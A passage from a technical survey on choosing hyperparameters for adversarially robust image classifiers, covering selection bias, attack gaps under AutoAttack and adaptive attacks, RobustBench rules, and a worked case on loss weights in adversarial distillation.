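Readers also need to know the search space. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges. A reader needs the ranges to tell whether the best setting was at the edge of the search space, and the number of trials to estimate the selection bias.

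### Fresh seeds for the chosen setting

How many new seeds the winning setting and the baseline's best setting need depends on how much robust accuracy varies between runs. If its standard deviation across seeds is $s$, the difference between two averages of $m$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. Detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ at two standard errors then takes about

$$m \approx \frac{8s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

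runs per method. With $s$ at half a point, that is two runs for a difference of one point and eight for half a point. Two runs are too few to estimate $s$, though, so five is a more sensible minimum.

In a grid of 25 settings, it is usually enough to train each once, then retrain the top three with five new seeds each. This takes 40 runs, compared with 125 for five seeds per setting. If the three are equally good, choosing the one with the highest average inflates its score by about 0.2 points. A developer who wants to remove this inflation can train the final choice a few more times and report only those new runs. It is best to list the individual scores as well as their average, so that readers can spot a collapsed run.

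## Testing the chosen model with attacks that played no part in choosing it

To detect an attack gap, the developer has to test the chosen network with an attack that had no influence on the choice. Retraining with new seeds only checks whether a setting's score is repeatable, and a setting that defeats PGD-10 in one run may well defeat it in the next five.

### Why more steps are not enough

The simplest final test is to run the selection attack for longer, but the extra steps often find few new adversarial examples. Croce and Hein observed that the loss under PGD usually stops rising after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. When they compared attacks with equal numbers of steps on 43 networks, changing the loss lowered accuracy much more than improving the step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best version of PGD with cross-entropy,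 54.0% with the same loss and their automatic step size, and 48.5% with the automatic step size and the DLR loss.

Habibi and colleagues' network with a random internal state is another example. Going from 10 to 100 PGD steps lowered its accuracy only from 79.8% to 76.1%, whereas adversarial images made on a different network had lowered it even further, to 70.6%.

Attacks also differ in how they search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attackers who can set a few pixels of an image to any value. One existing attack, sPGD, follows the gradient and accepts every step, while another, Sparse-RS, tries random changes and keeps only those that help. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change 20 pixels.

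| Network | sPGD (%) | Sparse-RS (%) | Both attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against sPGD | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Trained against sPGD with a TRADES loss | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| Trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 |

Under sPGD, the first network seems more than twice as robust as it does under random search. On both networks trained against sPGD, the pixels the gradient ranked highest tended to be the less useful ones to change, and an attack that accepts every step has no way to reject unhelpful changes.

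In the paper's simple model of the difference, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs ten of those to be useful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps.

Random search is the weaker attack on the third network, though. The final test should therefore combine attacks of different kinds, as AutoAttack does.

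The developer should also run the final attack on the baseline. If accuracy falls by $D_w$ for the winner and $D_b$ for the baseline when the final attack replaces the selection attack, then

$$\text{gain under final attack} = \text{gain under selection attack} - (D_w - D_b).$$

If only the winner's accuracy falls, the selection attack had favoured it.

### What AutoAttack did to published results

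Most of the papers that Croce and Hein re-examined had relied on PGD or a weaker attack. Of the 13 networks that lost more than ten points of accuracy under AutoAttack, eight lost more than 30. Even some researchers who had tried to follow published evaluation guidelines had overestimated their networks' robustness.

*RobustBench* made this test routine. The team behind the leaderboard runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on the submitters' figures, and labels an entry as unverified if nobody has shared the network's weights. It also excludes three kinds of network for which no standard attack is reliable:

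- networks whose gradients are zero for most inputs, for example because they round the pixel values;
- networks that use randomness when classifying;
- networks that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify.

Without these rules, a developer could rise on the leaderboard by making the attack fail. The same three features are warning signs in a hyperparameter search. For example, a developer who tunes a noise level or a rounding threshold by AutoAttack accuracy is relying on AutoAttack where it is least dependable.

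Gradient-based attacks can miss many adversarial images even when a network follows the rules. For the network with an unusual activation function described earlier, which had a published accuracy of 52.4%, Square Attack found many adversarial images that the three gradient-based attacks missed. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) beyond the other three. The leaderboard marks such entries as possibly unreliable.

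The team also invites outsiders to attack the listed networks and uses a separate column to show the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each. It says it does this partly to keep new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack.

### When AutoAttack picks the winner

Once developers choose settings by AutoAttack accuracy, AutoAttack is no longer an independent test of the chosen model. One example is MeanSparse, a modification that briefly seemed to improve on the best CIFAR-10 network.

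Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a finished robust network and add an operation before each activation function. If a value inside the network lies within $\alpha$ standard deviations of its average, the operation replaces it with the average. This is meant to remove small variations that an attacker can use but the classifier hardly needs. Since gradient descent cannot set $\alpha$, they searched for the value that gave the highest robustness without much loss of clean accuracy. Their comparison of values uses AutoAttack's APGD-CE. These are some of the results for one large CIFAR-10 network:

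| $\alpha$ | Clean, test (%) | APGD-CE, training images (%) | APGD-CE, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 93.27 | 93.44 | 73.87 |
| 0.15 | 93.27 | 93.69 | 74.40 |
| 0.20 | 93.26 | 93.75 | 74.52 |
| 0.25 | 93.24 | 93.71 | 74.74 |
| 0.30 | 93.17 | 93.49 | 74.63 |
| 0.40 | 92.88 | 92.48 | 73.90 |
| 0.50 | 92.37 | 89.76 | 72.37 |

Luck with the test images is a minor issue here. Someone who chose $\alpha$ on the training images would pick 0.20 instead of 0.25 and lose 0.2 points on the test set.

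The attack gap is more serious. Within the range set by $\alpha$, the output of the operation is constant, so its gradient is zero. A larger $\alpha$ therefore blocks more of the gradient that APGD follows, whether or not it makes the network more robust. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this masking and ran two checks. One used Square Attack, which needs no gradients, on a smaller network with $\alpha = 0.2$. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.3%, so some of the benefit did not seem to come from masking. But Square Attack is much weaker than APGD on this network, so the result is little evidence of robustness on images that only a stronger attack can break.

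Their second check used an attack designed to penalise changes that the new operation would block. The smaller network's accuracy was 53.6% under this attack, compared with 53.9% under PGD-50, and was still two points above the original network's. However, the attack's gradients still pass through the operation, where many of them vanish.

The attack recorded on RobustBench avoids this by using a smooth approximation. On the largest network, MeanSparse gained 1.57 points under AutoAttack but lost 0.61 under this attack.

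Habibi and colleagues also used one attack both to compare settings and to report the result. They listed ten configurations of their network under the randomised version of AutoAttack, with accuracies from almost zero to 76.6%. The gaps between the leading configurations are too large to be luck with the images. The attack gap still distorts their main comparison, between the network with and without a special pretraining method:

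| Attack | Without pretraining (%) | With pretraining (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised AutoAttack | 65.0 | 76.6 | 11.7 |
| Images from another network | 67.1 | 70.6 | 3.5 |
| Lower of the two | 65.0 | 70.6 | 5.6 |

Adding one simple attack halves the gain. AutoAttack was stronger than that attack on one version and weaker on the other, so its attack gap must differ between the two versions.

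### A defence that passed AutoAttack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", failed by a much larger margin. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and classifies them using several layers of one network. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' logits by subtracting each layer's highest logit, then each class's highest remaining value, and taking the third-highest result for each class, so that no single layer can decide the outcome. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

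Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the public version of this defence and added one improvement to their attack at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, using images made on a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
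| Same, averaging gradients over the model's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The figures come from only 100 test images, so they are uncertain by several points, but that cannot explain a 50-point fall. The most effective single change to the attack was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, make adversarial images for that version of the model, and then apply them to the original.

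The defence is random, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded it, and it is not evidence against AutoAttack on the networks the leaderboard accepts. But a developer tuning the noise level or the choice of layers in such a defence would have had no warning from AutoAttack.

Its designers had also pointed out that an unlimited attack on the network produces recognisable pictures of the target class, as is common with robust networks. The experiment shows that a network can have this property and still be easy to attack, so the property is not a safe criterion for choosing settings either.

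### How close AutoAttack usually comes

These examples are less of a concern for ordinary adversarial training, because AutoAttack usually gives nearly the same result as the best known attack when a network has standard layers and no randomness. Researchers have tested new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network for years. In 2021, according to *RobustBench*, the network's accuracy under the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 percentage points, and under the second and third by 0.04. Only one of about 100 entries for limited pixel changes carried the warning about Square Attack.

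Attacks can agree closely and still overestimate robust accuracy, since all of them might fail on the same vulnerable images. A certificate can limit this error by proving a minimum robust accuracy. The certified CIFAR-10 network described earlier has an attack gap of at most 0.4 points, though its robust accuracy is only about 33%.

Newer attacks can beat AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* cites one that was stronger on 16 of 20 defences. It targets a form of masking in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient. The 16 wins do not show how much stronger the attack was, though, and if every candidate's accuracy fell by the same few tenths of a point, the ranking would not change.

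So it is reasonable to choose a weight decay or a stopping time by AutoAttack accuracy. The risk is greater when the setting changes how the network computes its output, as MeanSparse's threshold does, or when the gain is only about one percentage point.

### Adapting the attack to the winner

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. They warn against running existing attacks with their default settings, because researchers developed both the attacks and the defaults on older defences. This warning matters even more after a hyperparameter search, because a developer who has tried 27 settings for the network and one for the attack has put nearly all the effort into the defence.

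They recommend using several sufficiently different attacks with carefully tuned settings, then asking why the defence might stop those attacks from working well. In a hyperparameter search, the setting that won is the obvious place to look. The examples so far suggest these matches:

| Tuned setting | How it can defeat an attack | Attack to add |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or rounding | Gradients become zero | Smooth approximation when computing gradients |
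| Noise level | Gradients change from one pass to the next | Average over many random draws |
| Temperature or scale of the logits | Cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero | Loss that does not depend on the scale |
| Rule for combining layers | Loss has many local maxima | Images made on a version with a simpler rule |
| Weight on the KL term | Loss surface becomes jagged | Square Attack with many restarts |

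The attacker should know the selected hyperparameters. Carlini and colleagues follow a principle from cryptography that a defence may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, but should not depend on hiding how it works. Under this principle, a defence may hide the fresh random draw it makes for each image, but not the noise level the developer selected.

The attack must also stay within the stated threat model. If a developer tuned a network for perturbations of up to 8/255, breaking it at 16/255 is informative but does not refute the claim that it is robust up to 8/255. The developer should fix the threat model before the hyperparameter search. Otherwise, they might be tempted to pick the perturbation limit at which the chosen model looks best.

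Trying an adaptive attack does not guarantee finding a good one. *RobustBench* cites work by Tramèr and colleagues from 2020 in which many defences fell to new adaptive attacks even though their designers had already tried some. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues argue, however, that breaking a defence now seldom requires new ideas and is mostly a matter of applying known techniques thoroughly. Someone checking a single tuned network can feasibly do this.

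They also used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that measures the attack instead of the defence. The tester replaces the network's final layer and trains the new one so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A competent attack should then succeed every time. The attack in the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" succeeded only 60% of the time, so it missed many adversarial examples that were certain to exist. A developer could run this test on both the winner and the baseline. If the selection attack passes on the baseline but not on the winner, their scores are not comparable.

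Attacks can have bugs too. An early version of Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The total change could be several times the limit, so the defence looked even weaker than it was. After Fort found the mistake, the attackers began saving the finished images and checking them with a program independent of the attack. In a hyperparameter search, such a bug could make the developer discard a good network.

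If the chosen model fails the final test, the developer can reasonably turn to the runner-up, but will then have used the final attack for selection. The developer should report this and hold back another kind of attack to test the model that is published.

### Automated attackers and checking tools

Writing an adaptive attack takes expertise, so researchers have tried to hand the work to AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether agents can break defences when given their code. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. According to *Auto-ART*, the best agent on simplified exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the defences in real research code. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in real research code.

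These agents date from early 2025, and AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably do considerably better. But a failed attempt by a single agent, old or new, is very weak evidence of robustness. On one exercise where clean accuracy was 84.6%, one agent left accuracy at 83.8% and another reduced it to 0.7%. It therefore makes more sense to run several agents and keep the strongest attack any of them finds.

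Other tools choose among existing attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automatically combines components like those of AutoAttack, aiming for a high success rate in few steps. A search over attacks can also overfit to the networks it uses. *RobustBench* notes that researchers have tried so many attacks on two popular test networks that some may work especially well on those two.

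*Auto-ART* is a testing tool with more than 50 attacks. Before running the slow ones, it screens each network with the stationary-condition check and with RDI, a quick measure of how well the network separates the classes internally. It reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged for gradient masking really had it. Its warnings therefore seem reliable, but the figure does not show how many masked networks pass without one.

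The Kendall rank correlation between RDI and AutoAttack was at least 0.81, where 1 means they rank the networks in the same order. At 0.81, they disagree about which network is better in roughly one pair out of ten. These are probably close pairs, which matter most at the end of a search. Song and colleagues, who proposed RDI, validated it only on convolutional networks. RDI is useful for discarding poor candidates early, but not for confirming the winner.

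### Leaving out whole families of attacks

A stricter test leaves an entire family of attacks out of both training and tuning. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) did this with several methods that train against more than one attack. They stopped each run when validation accuracy on the training attacks was highest, then tested the network on other attacks.

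On MNIST, the basic method trains on clean images and three attacks and minimises the average loss. A modified version, REx, also penalises differences between the losses, to keep any one attack from being much more successful than the rest. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on the attacks used in training, 63.2% and 63.4%. On attacks not used in training, the basic network had 3.4% accuracy and the REx network had 34.6%. A developer who validated only on the training attacks would have seen almost no difference between the networks, even with more validation data.

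Their CIFAR-10 results show that the choice of held-out attacks matters too. MSD, another of the methods, compares a step under each of three distance limits and takes the most damaging one. In each column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the group.

| Training method | Its own training attacks (%) | Attacks no method trained on (%) | All attacks outside its own training (%) | All attacks (%) |
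|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD | – | 28.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Average loss | 14.5 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| Average loss with REx | 29.2 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 23.5 |
| MSD | 45.8 | 27.4 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| MSD with REx | 48.2 | 30.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

The first column can't be used to compare the methods, because each has its own set of training attacks. MSD scores much higher there than the average loss with REx, partly because its set leaves out a C&W attack that reduces MSD's accuracy to 17.9%. In the second column, where every method faces the same attacks, MSD with REx ranks first. The average loss with REx ranks first in the last two columns.

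A score on held-out attacks can also measure something other than its name suggests. The second column mostly tests a larger perturbation limit and only slightly tests unfamiliar kinds of attack. Every figure in it is within 0.4 points of the network's accuracy under a single attack, a harder version of $\ell_\infty$ PGD. This attack must allow larger changes than 8/255, since AutoAttack at 8/255 leaves the PGD-trained network at 44.8% accuracy.

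Ibrahim and colleagues also tried attacks that shift an image's colours or bend its shapes. The network trained with the average loss and REx did best, with 63.5% accuracy against the colour attack and 31.8% against the shape attack, compared with 50.5% and 12.1% for plain PGD training. These results are useful to someone who expects such attacks, but they aren't evidence about the attack gap at 8/255, because they concern a different set of allowed changes.

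Larger benchmarks have the same limitation. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, which tests 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst attack for each network, accuracy is below random guessing. A worst case over such a wide range depends mainly on the strongest attacks, so it helps little in choosing between two loss weights for a narrower threat model.

For tuning, the held-out attacks should therefore use the same perturbation limit as the selection attack but a different method. A developer who tunes with PGD and APGD could reserve Square Attack and adversarial images generated against other networks. Good results on these make a large attack gap less likely, but they don't guarantee robustness to untested attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests.

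### Reporting what was tuned

A developer who has done all this should report it in enough detail for readers to see how the gain changes from one test to the next. The pixel-changing attack paper is a good model, although it proposes an attack, not a defence. The attack, GRS, uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels but keeps a change only if the loss improves.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* discloses that its final ImageNet settings came from comparing nine variants on two networks and 500 images, none of which appear in the main results. The paper lists every variant's score, then reports how much the chosen settings improved on the previous version, both on new images and on three networks that played no part in the choice.

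The next table shows this improvement, measured as how many more points robust accuracy fell when the attacker could change 50 pixels. The last column averages the results for individual seeds, which the paper also provides.

| Network | Used for selection | Selection images | New images, one seed | New images, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman ResNet-50 | Yes | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
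| Wong ResNet-50 | Yes | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Salman ResNet-18 | No | – | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| XCiT | No | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | No | – | 0.9 | 0.3 |

On the two networks used for selection, the average improvement was 2.5 points on the selection images and about the same on new ones, so luck with the images contributed little. On the other three networks, the average improvement was 1.3 points with one seed and 1.0 with three seeds. A paper that tested new images on the same two networks would have reported about twice the improvement that someone attacking another network should expect.

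Part of this difference is unrelated to selection. On the Salman ResNet-18, the older version already broke all but 5.6% of the images, so there was less room for improvement. The newer version reduced that remainder by 29%, as large a relative improvement as on the networks used for selection. On XCiT, which has a different type of architecture, the relative improvement was only 5%.

The paper also reports where the new settings made no difference. On CIFAR-10, they had no significant effect in any of 13 tests. Across all 13, the versions with and without the new settings each broke exactly 256 images that the other missed. The paper lists the networks on which the existing combination of attacks is still stronger than GRS.

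For a tuned defence, the corresponding table would give the gain over the baseline in three settings: validation images under the selection attack, test images under the same attack, and test images under attacks that played no part in the choice. A drop in the gain from the first setting to the second suggests luck with the images, while a drop from the second to the third suggests that the attack gap was larger for the winner than for the baseline.

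## A worked case: setting the loss weights in adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation trains a small student network on attacked images to imitate a larger robust teacher. Defensive distillation is a different method. The student's loss is a weighted sum of several terms, and the developer chooses the weights. The main papers report enough detail to check how the weights were chosen and how much of a reported gain remains when the new method and the one it is compared with get the same treatment.

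### The student's loss

Let $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give for a clean image $x$, and let $x'$ be the attacked version. The basic loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The clean term is small when the student does well on $x$. The adversarial term is small when the student's answer on $x'$ is close to the teacher's. The methods differ in the targets they give the student and in the attack they use during training:

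| Method | Clean term | Adversarial term | The training attack increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Cross-entropy of $S(x)$ with the label | KL between $S(x')$ and $T(x)$ | Cross-entropy of $S(x')$ with the label |
| RSLAD | KL between $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ | KL between $S(x')$ and $T(x)$ | KL between $S(x')$ and $T(x)$ |
| AdaAD | KL between $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ | KL between $S(x')$ and $T(x')$ | KL between $S(x')$ and $T(x')$ |

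Goldblum and colleagues introduced ARD in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019). It also divides the logits by a temperature. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021), Zi, Zhao and colleagues introduced RSLAD, which replaces the label with the teacher's probabilities in both the training attack and the loss. They also tested each change separately. With equal training time, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.7% for ARD, 50.4% with only the training attack changed, 49.9% with only the loss changed, and 51.5% with both changed.

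*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaAD, which also runs the teacher on the attacked image. Its attack searches for the image on which the student and teacher disagree most. AdaAD's symbol for the weight is $\lambda$ instead of $\alpha$.

IGDM is an extra term that a developer can add to any of these losses. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, wanted the student's output to change with the image in the same way as the teacher's. If $\delta$ is the attack's change to the image and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the networks' outputs, the term is

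$$\alpha \, D\big(f_S(x+\delta)-f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta)-f_T(x-\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference, usually by KL. Robust networks are nearly linear over such short distances, so each subtraction gives about twice the gradient multiplied by $\delta$. Matching the subtractions therefore matches the gradients in that direction, without having to compute them. In three robust teachers, the part of the output that a linear approximation missed was only 1.2% to 1.6%.

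SAAD gives each training image its own weight. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, start from AdaAD with IGDM and multiply the loss on image $i$ by $H_i$, the entropy of the teacher's answer on the attacked image. Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and highest when it is completely unsure, so the student learns mostly from images where the attack makes the teacher hesitate. A variant, SAAD-C, adds a clean term for the other images:

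$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H_i L_i \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i \big(1-\tilde H_i\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_i), S(x_i)\big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the AdaAD and IGDM loss on image $i$, and $\tilde H_i$ is the entropy divided by its maximum. The developer still has to choose $\beta$ and IGDM's $\alpha$.

### How the papers chose their weights

| Weight | Data | Attack | Grid | Checkpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
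| RSLAD's $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10 test set | PGD-20 with the step settings from TRADES | Ratios of adversarial to clean weight on both sides of 1 | Highest accuracy under the same attack |
| IGDM's $\alpha$ | Not stated; two published sweeps give test scores | Not stated; the sweeps give PGD-20 and AutoAttack | 15 values from 20 to 300 in the sweeps; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| SAAD-C's $\beta$ | Not stated; the published sweep gives test scores | AutoAttack, together with clean accuracy | Eight values from 0 to 0.5 in the published sweep | Not stated |

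None of the three papers mentions a validation set for choosing its weight. How much this matters depends on the shape of each sweep.

Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with RSLAD at different ratios of adversarial to clean weight. Robust accuracy rose quickly until the ratio reached 1, then stayed near 55.9%, peaking at a ratio of 5. The peak is only slightly above its neighbours, so choosing it on the test set can have inflated the result only slightly. But the sweep is not evidence that 5 is better than 1 or 2. A developer could choose among the ratios on this plateau by clean accuracy, but the sweep does not include it.

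A difference in training time had a larger effect on RSLAD's reported gain. In their main comparison, Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs and ARD for 200, and RSLAD led by 2.3 points under AutoAttack. When they also trained ARD for 300 epochs, in an appendix, the lead fell to 1.8 points.

Lee and colleagues say they found IGDM's $\alpha$ by grid search. They chose it separately for each combination of base method, dataset, teacher and student, and the values range from 0.2 to 220. The weight grows during training, from near zero to its full value in the last epoch. They left the base methods at their published settings, so they tuned only the new term.

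In their sweep for ARD with IGDM on CIFAR-100, this search could inflate the result only slightly. AutoAttack accuracy stays between 28.4% and 28.8% from $\alpha = 40$ to $\alpha = 300$. The reported setting, $\alpha = 100$, has the highest accuracy, but it classifies only one more test image correctly than $\alpha = 180$. Its accuracy is 0.14 points above the average over this range, while IGDM's total gain over ARD is 4.0 points. Lee and colleagues also tested a rival method, matching the gradients directly, with 13 weights from 1 to 10,000, and the best gained only 0.6 points over ARD.

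They also varied AdaAD's $\lambda$, because Huang and colleagues' implementation always sets it to 1, which removes the clean term. The results are for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100:

| $\lambda$ | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.48 | 25.51 |
| 0.50 | 65.44 | 27.24 |
| 0.75 | 64.98 | 27.42 |
| 1.00 | 64.43 | 27.82 |

Robust accuracy is highest at $\lambda = 1$, so the usual setting is sensible for someone who cares only about robustness. But each step towards 1 lowers clean accuracy, and a developer who averages clean and robust accuracy would choose 0.5. The last step, from 0.75 to 1, adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. The paper's main results give AdaAD a robust accuracy of 28.06% instead of 27.82%, at the same clean accuracy, so the figures for a single setting differ by 0.24 points, more than half the gain from that last step.

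For SAAD-C, Lee and Chung ran a small grid search for the $\beta$ with the highest clean accuracy whose AutoAttack accuracy was still comparable to SAAD's. They don't say which images they used. But the scores in their published sweep for $\beta = 0.2$, the value they chose for CIFAR-10, are identical to those in the main table of test results. The search therefore probably used the test set. These are some of the values:

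| $\beta$ | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.69 | 50.35 |
| 0.10 | 85.49 | 50.14 |
| 0.15 | 85.91 | 49.90 |
| 0.20 | 86.39 | 49.72 |
| 0.25 | 87.93 | 47.02 |
| 0.30 | 88.13 | 42.65 |
| 0.50 | 88.19 | 40.78 |

The choice depends on the meaning of "comparable", which has no stated definition. A developer willing to lose half a point of robustness would choose 0.15, and one willing to lose 0.7 points would choose 0.2. Chance variation in the test images is a minor concern, because the differences in clean accuracy are large and steady. The greater risk is that a small change in the dataset or the teacher could make 0.2 a bad setting, since raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers robust accuracy by seven points.

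### Why inherited weights mislead

Most developers take these weights from an earlier paper, often together with a new teacher. To see why this is risky, suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of $q$ on an attacked image and the teacher's target for it is $p$. The derivative of the adversarial term with respect to the student's logit for that class is

$$\alpha\,(q-p).$$

If the student assigns the correct class a probability of 50% and the teacher assigns it 60%, the pull on the logit is $0.1\alpha$. If the teacher assigns it 99%, the pull is $0.49\alpha$, close to the $0.5\alpha$ from an ordinary label. The same $\alpha$ can therefore produce a pull about five times as strong with one teacher as with another.

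Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with 15 teachers from RobustBench and six distillation methods. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for six of the teachers and three of the methods. WRN stands for WideResNet, a family of large networks, and the numbers after it are the depth and width.

| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy (%) | RSLAD student (%) | AdaAD student (%) | IGDM student (%) |
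|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 44.68 | 44.75 |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 52.14 | 52.28 |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 43.01 | 44.26 |
| Carmon, WRN-28-10 | 59.53 | 49.56 | 51.26 | 51.53 |
| Chen, WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 53.24 | 53.45 |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 55.54 | 45.33 | 48.95 | 49.69 |

The leaderboard's top network is one of the worst teachers. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's robust accuracy and the average accuracy of its students is about −0.3. Five teachers' students were on average less robust than a student trained with TRADES and no teacher, which had 46.46% robust accuracy.

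The size of a method's gain also depends on the teacher. AdaAD leads RSLAD by 3.6 points with Sehwag's teacher and by 0.6 with Bartoldson's. The methods' ranking is more stable, since IGDM is first or tied for first with every teacher.

Zi and colleagues had already noticed that better teachers don't always help. When they used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student with each of six teachers, a medium-sized teacher gave the best result, and they suggested that a very large teacher is too complex for a small student to copy. But all six students had between 50.3% and 51.5% accuracy, and the teacher that gave the best result was also the one they had used to study the loss weight. Lee and Chung's table is harder to explain by size, because four of their teachers share the WRN-28-10 architecture and the students of those four average from 41.8% to 48.5%.

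Lee and Chung found a much better predictor, which they call transferability. It compares the teacher's outputs on three versions of each training image: the clean image, one attacked using the student, and one attacked using the teacher. An image counts as transferable if the teacher's output on the student-attacked version is at least as close to its output on the teacher-attacked version as to its output on the clean one. The share of transferable images was 98% for Chen's WRN-34-10 and 20% for Bartoldson's network. Across the 15 teachers, this share has a correlation of about 0.94 with the students' average accuracy. However, a developer can't use it to choose a teacher in advance, because measuring it requires a trained student.

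Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for the cause in training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six methods and examined each at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For the larger WRN-34-10 architecture, only 1,559 images were this hard. A large teacher may therefore be confident about images on which the student can match it only by memorising noise, which leads to robust overfitting. An unsure teacher has little effect on the student for these images, because $p$ is close to $q$.

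They proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network and then tested it on CIFAR-10. As they replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, the students of a confident teacher lost robustness, while those of an unsure teacher remained stable. The 2025 paper has further evidence that confidence itself is harmful. When Lee and Chung made a good teacher's answers more confident by mixing in the true label, the student's robust overfitting increased.

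The 2026 study also compared five distillation methods under two teachers. One teacher was confident on the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 0.06, and the other was uncertain, with an average of 1.88 out of a maximum of 2.30.

| Method | Confident teacher: final AutoAttack (%) | Confident teacher: drop from peak (points) | Unsure teacher: final AutoAttack (%) | Unsure teacher: drop from peak (points) |
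|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 | 8.04 | 49.62 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49 | 7.62 | 48.66 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 | 7.42 | 49.86 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 | 8.03 | 52.08 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91 | 5.06 | 52.73 | 0.71 |

IAD is similar to ARD but relies less on the teacher for images where the teacher gives the correct class a low probability. Switching teachers changes the average by ten points, about twice the difference between the best and worst methods under either teacher. The choice of teacher also determines whether early stopping matters. Zi and colleagues' RSLAD student lost only 0.3 points under PGD between its best and last checkpoints, so anyone who copied their settings would have seen little reason to stop early.

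These experiments show that the results change with the teacher. They don't directly show that the best weight changes, because none of them trained the same method with several weights under several teachers. Lee and colleagues chose different values of $\alpha$ for different teachers, such as 15, 50 and 70 for AdaAD with IGDM on CIFAR-100, but if the plateau there is as flat as the one for ARD, these differences could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that the effect of a weight changes between datasets. Lee and Chung used $\beta = 0.5$ on CIFAR-100, where it lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. In their CIFAR-10 sweep, the same value lowered it by almost ten points.

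### Auditing a lead of 0.14 points

Lee and Chung compared SAAD with IGDM using a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 and Chen's larger teacher, WRN-34-20:

| Attack | IGDM (%) | SAAD (%) | SAAD's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.31 | 85.78 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 62.90 | 62.77 | −0.13 |
| PGD-20 | 57.28 | 57.25 | −0.03 |
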